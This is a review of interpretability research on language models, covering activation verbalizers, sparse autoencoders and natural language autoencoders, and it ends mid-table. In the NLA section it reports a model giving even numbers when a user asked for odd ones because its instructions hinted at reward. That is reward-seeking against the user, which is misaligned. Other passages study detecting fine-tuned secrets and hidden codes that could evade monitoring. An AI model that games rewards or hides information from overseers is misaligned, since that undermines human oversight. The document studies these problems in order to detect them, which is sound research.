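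The benchmark came from earlier work on these methods. It has six categories of fact, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product, and an answer counts as correct if the right word appears within the first 20 tokens. Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each with 8 billion parameters, and used a copy of each model to verbalize that model's activations. As a baseline, they gave the same model the input text and the question, but no activations.

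For Llama 3, the text-only baseline and LIT both scored 0.64 on average, and Patchscopes scored 0.38. For Ministral, the baseline scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. Patchscopes did worst even though it had an easier test. It produced one answer for each layer of the second model, and a question counted as correct if any of these answers was right. Patchscopes was also unstable, as its Llama 3 average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the same evaluation was run one input at a time instead of in parallel.

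The baseline in Li and colleagues' comparison was the same model as the target, so when it reads the text, it computes the same kind of activations and can use the same knowledge. Verbalizers drawing on knowledge inside the target therefore need not beat the baseline, contrary to what Li and colleagues argue. One would expect a tie both from a verbalizer that reads the target perfectly and from one that recovers only the text and answers from its own knowledge. The benchmark cannot distinguish these cases, so high scores on it are weak evidence about the target.

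### Rebuilding the text first

Li and colleagues then checked whether the second explanation was feasible. They trained inverse models on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild the input text from activations at layer 15. Given the activations of all tokens, a Llama inverter reached a BLEU score of 95.46 on the benchmark's texts. BLEU measures overlap in words and phrases, and 100 is a perfect match. Given only the last token's activation, the best inverter, a smaller model called T5-Base, scored 13.34. Its errors show that it filled in missing details. For example, from the activation for "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", it rebuilt the sentence structure and the year but named the Emirates Stadium instead of Pizza Hut Park.

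They gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3 that had no access to the activations. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Source of the answer | Currency | Food's country | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Product's company | Star's constellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| LIT | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
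| Text rebuilt from all activations | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Patchscopes | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Text rebuilt from one activation | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Text rebuilt from all activations was as useful as the original. LIT scored 0.08 higher on each of the two athlete categories. The advantage could reflect knowledge read from the target, but LIT's training in short answers also helps when only the first 20 tokens count. With a single activation, rebuilding the text worked better than Patchscopes in three categories and much worse in the other three. Limiting Patchscopes to one source layer and one answer lowered its scores to between 0.06 and 0.16.

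The experiment shows that a verbalizer could do well on this benchmark by recovering the text and then answering from it, but not that LIT or Patchscopes works this way internally.

### Input information and added information

An activation can carry information about the input, such as the name in a prompt, and information the target model added from its training, such as the country it associates with that name. Li and colleagues call information privileged if it can be accessed from a model's internal states but not from outside the model, by prompting it, for instance.

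Both kinds can be written as mutual information. Let X be the input, R the activation and W the identity of the target model. For a given target, the information about the input is I(X;R). The added information is I(W;R|X), which is how much the activation reveals about which model produced it, given the input. Suppose one model has learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and another that he comes from France, and a researcher tosses a coin to choose which one to run on the prompt "My name is Mohammad Aziz". An activation that reveals the associated country gives 1 bit about which model ran, while the prompt alone gives 0 bits.

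A low inversion error is evidence only about I(X;R). If an inverse model returns "My name is Mohammad Aziz", this shows that the name is in the activation, but the inverse model would return the same sentence for both models. A layer that only copied the word vectors would allow perfect inversion while adding nothing. But perfect inversion doesn't rule out added information, because an activation can contain both the name and the country.

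### When the verbalizer and the target know different facts

To separate the two kinds, Li and colleagues trained the target on facts that the verbalizer had never seen. They invented 72 people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and fine-tuned the target on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. The verbalizer then answered questions about each person from the target's activations on the prompt "My name is" followed by the person's name.

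The attributes came in three versions. In the first, they fitted the name, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In the second, they were shuffled among the people, so that, for example, he came from France and liked skiing. The third used invented names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays zephyrball. The table gives the share of countries that each method correctly named for Llama 3.

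| Attributes | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The other rows weaken the case that LIT's 0.72 reflects access to the target's knowledge. When the attributes were invented, every method scored zero on all six. When they were shuffled, Patchscopes still scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games, probably because there are few common answers and it had many attempts. The verbalizer's answers for the target trained on shuffled facts matched the original attributes more often than the ones the target had learned, because the verbalizer was reporting its own associations with the names.

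The zeros are hard to interpret. The target could recall most of the invented facts when asked, but it may not retrieve someone's favourite sport while processing "My name is". Li and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe, using a larger set of 200 invented people with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probe was right 18% to 38% of the time on people held out from its training, where random guessing would be right at least 10% of the time. This is weak evidence that the activations held the facts. A verbalizer that has never seen the word "Veloria" is also unlikely to produce it, even if it can detect that the target associates the name with some country.

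A reversed experiment gives stronger evidence for their conclusion. The verbalizer had been trained on facts about the invented people, but the target, an ordinary Llama 3, had not. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would score zero. LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. When both models had been trained on such facts, the scores were no better, at 0.15 to 0.33 for LIT and 0.18 to 0.47 for Patchscopes. The comparison is rough, because this second test used people held out from the verbalizer's training. Some correct answers in the reversed experiment may be lucky guesses from a short list of possibilities, but the verbalizer learned that list in its own training and could not have got it from the ordinary Llama 3.

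### Can verbalizers recover what the target added?

Li and colleagues tested two methods on fairly small models and don't claim that verbalization can never reveal what a target knows. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Activation Oracles* that it sometimes can. They train their verbalizers like LIT but on a wider mix of about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and prediction of the words before or after an activation.

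One test used 20 versions of the language model Gemma, each fine-tuned to give hints about a different secret word without ever stating it. The verbalizer named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is good evidence that it reported information the fine-tuned models had added to what was in the prompt, because the prompts did not mention the secret and the verbalizer had trained only on the original Gemma's activations. In another test, the verbalizer uncovered hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt contained the instructions in encoded form, and a capable reader could have decoded them.

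Karvonen and colleagues also gave the verbalizer the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's activations on the same prompt. This subtraction removes much of what the two models have in common, including information about the prompt. Even when the prompt was innocuous, the verbalizer could identify that one fine-tuned model had been trained to give risky financial advice.

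The secret words were ordinary ones such as "gold" and "moon", which a verbalizer can easily produce, unlike Li and colleagues' invented countries. That may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Still, a verbalizer that is right 21% of the time is usually wrong, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones.

### Training a verbalizer to invent less

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that invention grew as verbalizers trained by reconstruction improved. Zhao, He and colleagues tried to reduce invention directly with a method called AVPO, introduced in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* in September 2026. AVPO first rebuilds the source text from the last token's activation, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone,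 so a user can inspect the text behind each answer.

The inverter trains in two stages. It first learns to reproduce about 166,000 short texts from their activations. It then generates eight candidate reconstructions per text, and a reward ranks them:

reward = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × overlap in names and numbers.

For the gist and detail scores, another language model uses only the reconstruction to answer one question about the main idea and one about a specific fact, and a judge compares the answers with the source. The overlap score falls if the reconstruction omits names or numbers or adds new ones. Training raises the probability of better candidates relative to worse ones. Zhao and colleagues repeat this for several rounds.

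With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the inverter, the average of the gist and detail scores rose from 0.389 to 0.624 on activations from Llama 3.1, where the best earlier method scored 0.492. On activations from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average rose from 0.411 to 0.638, compared with 0.516 for the best earlier method. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the model that answered and judged the test questions also supplied the rewards during training. The reconstructions also became more repetitive. For Llama, the share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

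A more direct test measured invented content on 250 one-sentence medical summaries, a kind of text the inverter had not trained on. The test used a Llama inverter to read Llama activations. UAV is an earlier verbalizer with a similar adapter. In the last row, the answering model gets no context.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex | Key medical finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
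| LIT | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| UAV | 0.08 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| AVPO, first stage only | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| AVPO, after four rounds | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| No context | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

AVPO invented far fewer names than the other methods, but it almost never gave the right one. The first stage alone invented even fewer, so the reward did not cause the improvement. A more likely explanation is that the other methods have to answer a direct question about the patient's name, while AVPO's reconstruction can leave the name out. The later rounds also reduced accuracy on the patient's sex to the level of answers given without any context.

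AVPO addresses the worry that verbalizers invent details about the input, but not Li and colleagues' main criticism. In one experiment, they rebuilt the text and then answered from it, which showed that a benchmark could be passed without access to anything the target had added. AVPO has the same structure, and a perfect version would return the prompt, which the user already has. Its reward also penalizes added information. If the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, and the inverter correctly decoded this from the activation, the word "France" would lower the overlap score because it was not in the prompt.

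## Does reconstructing activations well show that the right features were found?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation as a sum of a few entries from its learned dictionary, whereas a verbalizer describes it in language. Researchers look at which inputs activate each dictionary entry, give the entry a name such as "legal terminology", and treat it as one of the network's own features. Nobody has a list of the network's true features to compare the dictionary with, so much of the evidence has been how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

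### Sums of a few directions

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can store more features than it has dimensions, because each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at a time. An activation x is then

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m,

where f₁ to f_m are the feature directions, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and most of the coefficients a are zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how an SAE looks for such a sum. Its encoder computes a list of coefficients z, using a function σ that sets most of them to zero:

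z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).

Its decoder adds up the dictionary directions d₁ to d_m, weighted by these coefficients:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec.

In the original design σ is a ReLU, so no coefficient is negative, and training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero. Newer designs limit the number of active entries in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for each activation. BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch, so some activations get more than k entries and others fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries.

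Any 100 independent directions can exactly rebuild every activation of 100 numbers, so without a limit on active entries, low error would be little evidence that the right features were found. If an SAE can use only 20 active entries, a wrong direction should raise the error because few others can compensate for it. Researchers therefore took low error with few active entries as a sign that the dictionary matched the network's own features.

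### Two dictionaries for the same data

Suppose a network has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and produces the activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). Dictionary A contains the true directions. Dictionary B contains (3, 1) and (1, 3), both scaled to length 1.

| Activation | Coefficients with A | Coefficients with B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 3.16 and 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | 1.58 and 1.58 |
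| (1, 3) | 1 and 3 | 0 and 3.16 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all three activations exactly. The coefficients add up to 4 with A and 3.16 with B, so B, the wrong dictionary, has the lower training loss. It also uses fewer entries. More data of the same kind would not help, because the two features always occur together and the data gives no basis for separating them.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) lists four conditions under which separate training runs should find nearly the same dictionary and coefficients. The reconstruction error has to be low, the data has to be dense, dictionary entries that are active together have to point in sufficiently different directions, and entries have to occur in varied enough combinations. Low error is only one of these conditions, and the true features in the example don't meet the last one.

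Even with a fixed dictionary, different sets of coefficients can reconstruct the same activation equally well. The directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) add up to (1.2, 0, 0), and so do (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). If a dictionary contains all four, an encoder can use either pair to reconstruct the activation (1.2, 0, 0), with the same error and the same number of entries. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, this kind of ambiguity affects every encoder.

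### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features in synthetic data, where the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the ideal settings for this data, with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some entry was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

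In the more realistic version, some features were active in about 6% of activations and others in only about three in a million. All four newer designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. At these frequencies, the rarer half of the features account for less than 1% of all feature activity, so an SAE could miss all of them and lose almost no explained variance.

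Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, however. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, and the other two recovered about as few. An SAE that uses 20 of 3,200 entries at a time has more than 10⁵¹ possible combinations, and for most activations some combination will come fairly close even if every direction is wrong.

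TopK recovered 99.9% of the equally frequent features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK has to use 20 entries for each activation, whereas BatchTopK can use 30 for a difficult one and 10 for an easy one. TopK's fixed number happens to fit this data, in which every activation combines about 20 features. So SAEs can recover the true features, but whether they do depends on assumptions built into the design, and the reconstruction score does not show whether those assumptions hold. When the feature frequencies were uneven, a dictionary with 43% of the features had the same score as one with 7%.

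A second synthetic benchmark, with correlated features, gave a similar result. TopK with 20 active entries and BatchTopK with 100 explained almost the same share of the variance (0.897 and 0.891), but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest entry was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK. For a real network, nobody knows how many features are active at once or how they are correlated.

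### Autoencoders with random parts

Real activations have no known features to recover, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn less. They used two layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 entries. The first version had a frozen dictionary of random directions and learned only its encoder and biases. The second had a nearly frozen dictionary, in which each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a frozen random encoder and learned the dictionary and the activation thresholds.

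Besides explained variance, they used three common tests:

- For interpretability, a language model describes each entry and then predicts its activations from the description, much as in the experiment by Heap and colleagues. Guessing is right half the time.
- Sparse probing picks the entry that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews and trains a classifier on that entry alone. Guessing again scores 0.5.
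- Causal editing replaces some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

The restricted versions' headline scores are close to those of the fully trained SAE, but no single restricted version achieved all of them. The restricted versions scored 0.79 on explained variance against 0.85 for the fully trained SAE, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The table gives the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active entries.

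| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Nearly frozen dictionary | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen dictionary | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The figures for reconstruction and editing came from the nearly frozen dictionary, and the figure for probing came from the fully frozen one. The frozen dictionary's directions were not purely random, because they were drawn to match the spread of real activations. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, the frozen dictionary explained only 0.430 of the variance.

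"Match" therefore overstates the overall result. Across all layers and models, the fully trained SAE's lead was statistically significant in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Still, most of the probing score can be achieved without learned directions, since the frozen dictionary achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. A likely reason is that the dictionary has tens of thousands of entries, so some will correlate with almost any concept.

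Some of the near ties probably reflect the test more than the SAEs. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen version of JumpReLU had an explained variance of 0.000 and probing accuracy at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Since an SAE that reconstructs nothing can score that high, a causal editing score of about 0.5 on this layer is not evidence of useful features.

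### How much can a nearly frozen dictionary learn?

A cosine similarity of 0.8 arguably leaves a lot of room for learning. It corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, so an entry of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction. The entry could therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true feature that was perpendicular to that starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

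Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out close alignment with a given feature, but not the partial alignment just described, and their figures suggest that partial alignment is enough for good reconstruction. When the directions started as evenly drawn random ones, explained variance was 0.430 with no movement, 0.691 with a limit of 0.95, 0.785 with a limit of 0.8, and 0.852 with no limit. The nearly frozen dictionary, with its limit of 0.8, therefore got 84% of the improvement available from training the directions, so it is a poor stand-in for an SAE that has learned nothing.

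Another problem is that the encoder could learn freely in both versions with a restricted dictionary. The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test of whether these scores require learning, and the gap from the fully trained SAE was larger in that test. Only about 30% of the entries with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

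Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing useful, which is the claim the objection weakens. The nearly frozen dictionary still supports their criticism, because it shows that good reconstruction and editing don't require directions that closely match the network's features. They also noticed that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most directions had hardly moved, and finished at 0.86. If that is typical, much of an ordinary SAE's score comes from small adjustments to random directions.

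Some tests do separate trained directions from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses SAEs to check predictions about clinical trials. For each attribute of a trial, it chose the single entry that best detected the attribute on half of the data, then scored that entry on the other half. The average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.40 for SAE entries, 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for single neurons. But a probe on the SAE entries was only 1.8 percentage points better than one on random directions at predicting whether a trial would be completed (interval −1.2 to +4.9). Random directions can therefore carry the information about as well when used together, even though they are much worse individually, which matters to researchers who name individual entries.

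### Do separate runs find the same features?

If an SAE finds the network's own features, a second SAE trained on the same network should find them too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was modestly worse with 5 million tokens and generally very close to the reference with 25 million.

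They paired each entry with a partner in the reference twice, once by encoder weights and once by dictionary directions. The weaker criterion requires both partners to be the same, and the strict one also requires both cosine similarities to exceed 0.7. The table gives the percentage of entries that met each criterion for Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict |
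|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 | 83.5 | 28.9 |

BatchTopK's reconstruction was already close to its final quality when only about a sixth of its entries strictly matched the reference. Having the same partner does not by itself show that two entries respond to the same thing. In one pair with moderate similarity, the smaller SAE's entry responded to medical topics and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

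These percentages may be too favourable. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues published, both entries have the same index number, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in dictionaries of at least 16,384 entries. The runs probably started from the same random directions, and if so, some of the agreement comes from that shared start. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same entries if, among other conditions, all the best solutions share the same features. Without that condition, more data may not make the entries converge.

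Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the random start, and counted how often each entry reappeared in the other runs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable entries hardly affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. The unstable entries responded mostly to rare surface patterns such as fragments of words.

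The unstable entries occupied much the same part of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise either. This can happen in a plane, for example, where three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point using at most two of them, and so can the same three after any rotation within the plane. Each run may then find the right plane but choose different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. They do not claim that all instability in real networks arises this way.

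Their results also show that explained variance is a poor guide to stability. A TopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE both explained 0.902 of the variance, but 11.8% of entries were unstable in the first and 3.8% in the second. Allowing the TopK SAE more active entries improved its reconstruction but made it less stable. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Stability distinguished a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights, which automatic explanations often fail to do.

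A stable entry can still be wrong. In the example with two dictionaries, the wrong one has the lower loss, so every successful run would end up with it. Agreement between runs rules out features that depend on the random start, but not errors that all the runs share.

### Comparing what two entries do

Two SAE entries can point in similar directions but be active on different inputs, so Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of removing each. Li subtracted one entry's contribution from a layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP, networks that turn images into vectors, and recorded how the network's output changed. Li then did the same for the entry's partner in an SAE trained from another random start. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

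Across three combinations of network, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. In the first combination, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and dictionary similarities both above 0.7 failed. Entries can therefore count as the same even under Ghosh and colleagues' strict criterion when removing them has different effects.

No pair passed when the second SAE had a frozen dictionary of random directions, although such SAEs explained 82% to 89% of the variance, compared with 90% to 96% for trained ones. (They also used two to five times as many active entries.) This looks like a decisive advantage over reconstruction error, but the random dictionaries had almost no chance of passing. Li gives a formula for the error at the layer where the removal takes place:

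1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ measures how closely their coefficients agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. The smallest value this can take for any r is 1 − (cρ)², so an error of at most a quarter requires c to be at least 0.87. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is very unlikely to come that close to a learned one. The pass rates between trained SAEs are therefore more informative than the zeros.

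The formula is also useful because it requires no computation in the later layers. With the same limit of a quarter, it predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across random starts alongside reconstruction error. The formula would let them do this with little computation, and it takes account of when entries are active as well as where they point.

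## Are text explanations true if the activation can be rebuilt from them?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds an activation from a few paragraphs of English instead of from dictionary entries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It needs no labelled examples, and anyone can read its output. But its score only measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, not whether the text is true.

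### Training the two models

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word's embedding would normally go. It then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study. It reads only the passages, and a learned linear map turns its final activation into an estimate of the original activation.

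Plain copies fail at this because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text cut off at random points and ask which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's description from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. Claude never has access to the activation, so its descriptions are guesses based on the text. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

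In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reward for each description is the negative of its reconstruction error. Training makes higher-reward descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to lower its error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it produced after the supervised stage. For three Claude models, FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

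Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar system, published in March 2026. Its descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Yet they often kept the general situation but changed the details. For example, when the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

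### What the objective leaves free

Suppose a verbalizer wrote "France" for every text about Spain and "Spain" for every text about France. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it would learn to turn "France" into an activation about Spain. The reconstruction error and the mutual information between text and activation would be the same as if the labels were correct, because swapping two labels loses no information. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

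Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. They rely on the verbalizer's supervised start, and a penalty for departing from it, to give the text both properties. But the penalty favours true descriptions only if the verbalizer's descriptions were true at the start.

The objective can also fail to reward a true claim. Lek and colleagues show this with a short calculation. The released systems scale the activation h and the reconstruction u to length 1, so the squared error is 2 − 2h·u, where h·u is the sum of their products, number by number. If μ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the lowest average error a reconstructor can achieve is

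2 − 2 × (length of μ).

Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that correctly narrows it to the first two provides 1 bit of information. But the average of those two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four, so reconstructing the activation as the average gives the same squared error with or without the description, and the verbalizer's score doesn't improve.

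Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with a diffusion model that can represent all the activations compatible with a description, instead of only their average. The share of claims that the source text did not support fell from 84% under the ordinary objective to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B. The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. Most claims were still unsupported, which is unsurprising because the new objective doesn't check claims against the text either.

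### Evidence that the explanations are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores improved with training on all five tests for all three Claude models, although some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose only from 83% to 86% on a text classification test. The researchers point out that a language model with the full text would probably do well on every test. The results are good evidence that the explanations contain information about the input, but not that they reveal anything a reader of the input would miss.

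They then looked for hidden codes by rewriting the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. If particular words carried a private code between the two models, a paraphrase should destroy it. Paraphrasing, reordering the points and translating into French all lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found much the same for a released Qwen NLA. Having another model reword an explanation typically moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as swapping in an explanation of a different conversation did.

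These tests rule out codes that depend on exact wording, but not codes that depend on meaning. If an explanation wrongly mentions France, a paraphrase of it would still mention France, and the reconstructor could still turn it into an activation about Spain.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and found that removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than removing an unrelated false one. Both patterns were noisy, so the change in error is a poor indicator of whether a particular claim is true.

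The researchers also used edited explanations to change what the target model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words throughout, then ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's own activation. When the intervention was strong enough, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but this worked only about half the time and some completions were odd.

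In another case, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because its instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. Odd answers were more common after changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation than after adding a random vector. This test is more informative than the rhyme example because the edit does not contain the answer. However, the result is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

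Steering of this kind shows that the reconstructor can turn an English sentence into a direction that affects the model, but it can work even if the original explanation is inaccurate. A reconstructor that had learned a good direction for "mouse" could steer a model towards mice even if the verbalizer had been wrong about the rabbit.

### How often the claims are false

The explanation at the line break of the rabbit couplet also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such false claims, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, an explanation of a text on Korean historical records named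 a real chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

The results are worse for open models. Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released and found that 76% to 93% of the claims in their explanations had no support in the source text. Yet a language model that read only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates about 97% to 99% of the time. An explanation can therefore identify its text very well even though most of its claims are false.

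### Starting from false descriptions

In a July 2026 study, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested how much the explanations depend on Claude's initial guesses. Their study, which Lek and colleagues discuss, is the independent attempt on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned in the first section. They used Anthropic's released code and varied only the descriptions Claude wrote for the supervised stage.

In the mildest version, every description included an added sentence stating that Carthage must be destroyed. After supervised training, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning ran for 780 steps and removed the sentence from all explanations in fewer than 100. Explanations are limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never varies uses up space without helping the reconstructor.

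They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions so that it would be hard to separate from the content. Mentions of Carthage disappeared almost as quickly, falling to 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end there were two mentions in 1,000 explanations, neither affectionate. Training on reconstruction can therefore remove an irrelevant opinion that came from Claude.

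In the third version, Claude had to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. Describing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it claimed the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Some of what it wrote was still true, and it almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly.

Zhang and Turner compared the resulting NLA with one trained on normal descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged whether each was plausible, meaning true of the text.

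| Measure | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after supervised training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after supervised training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

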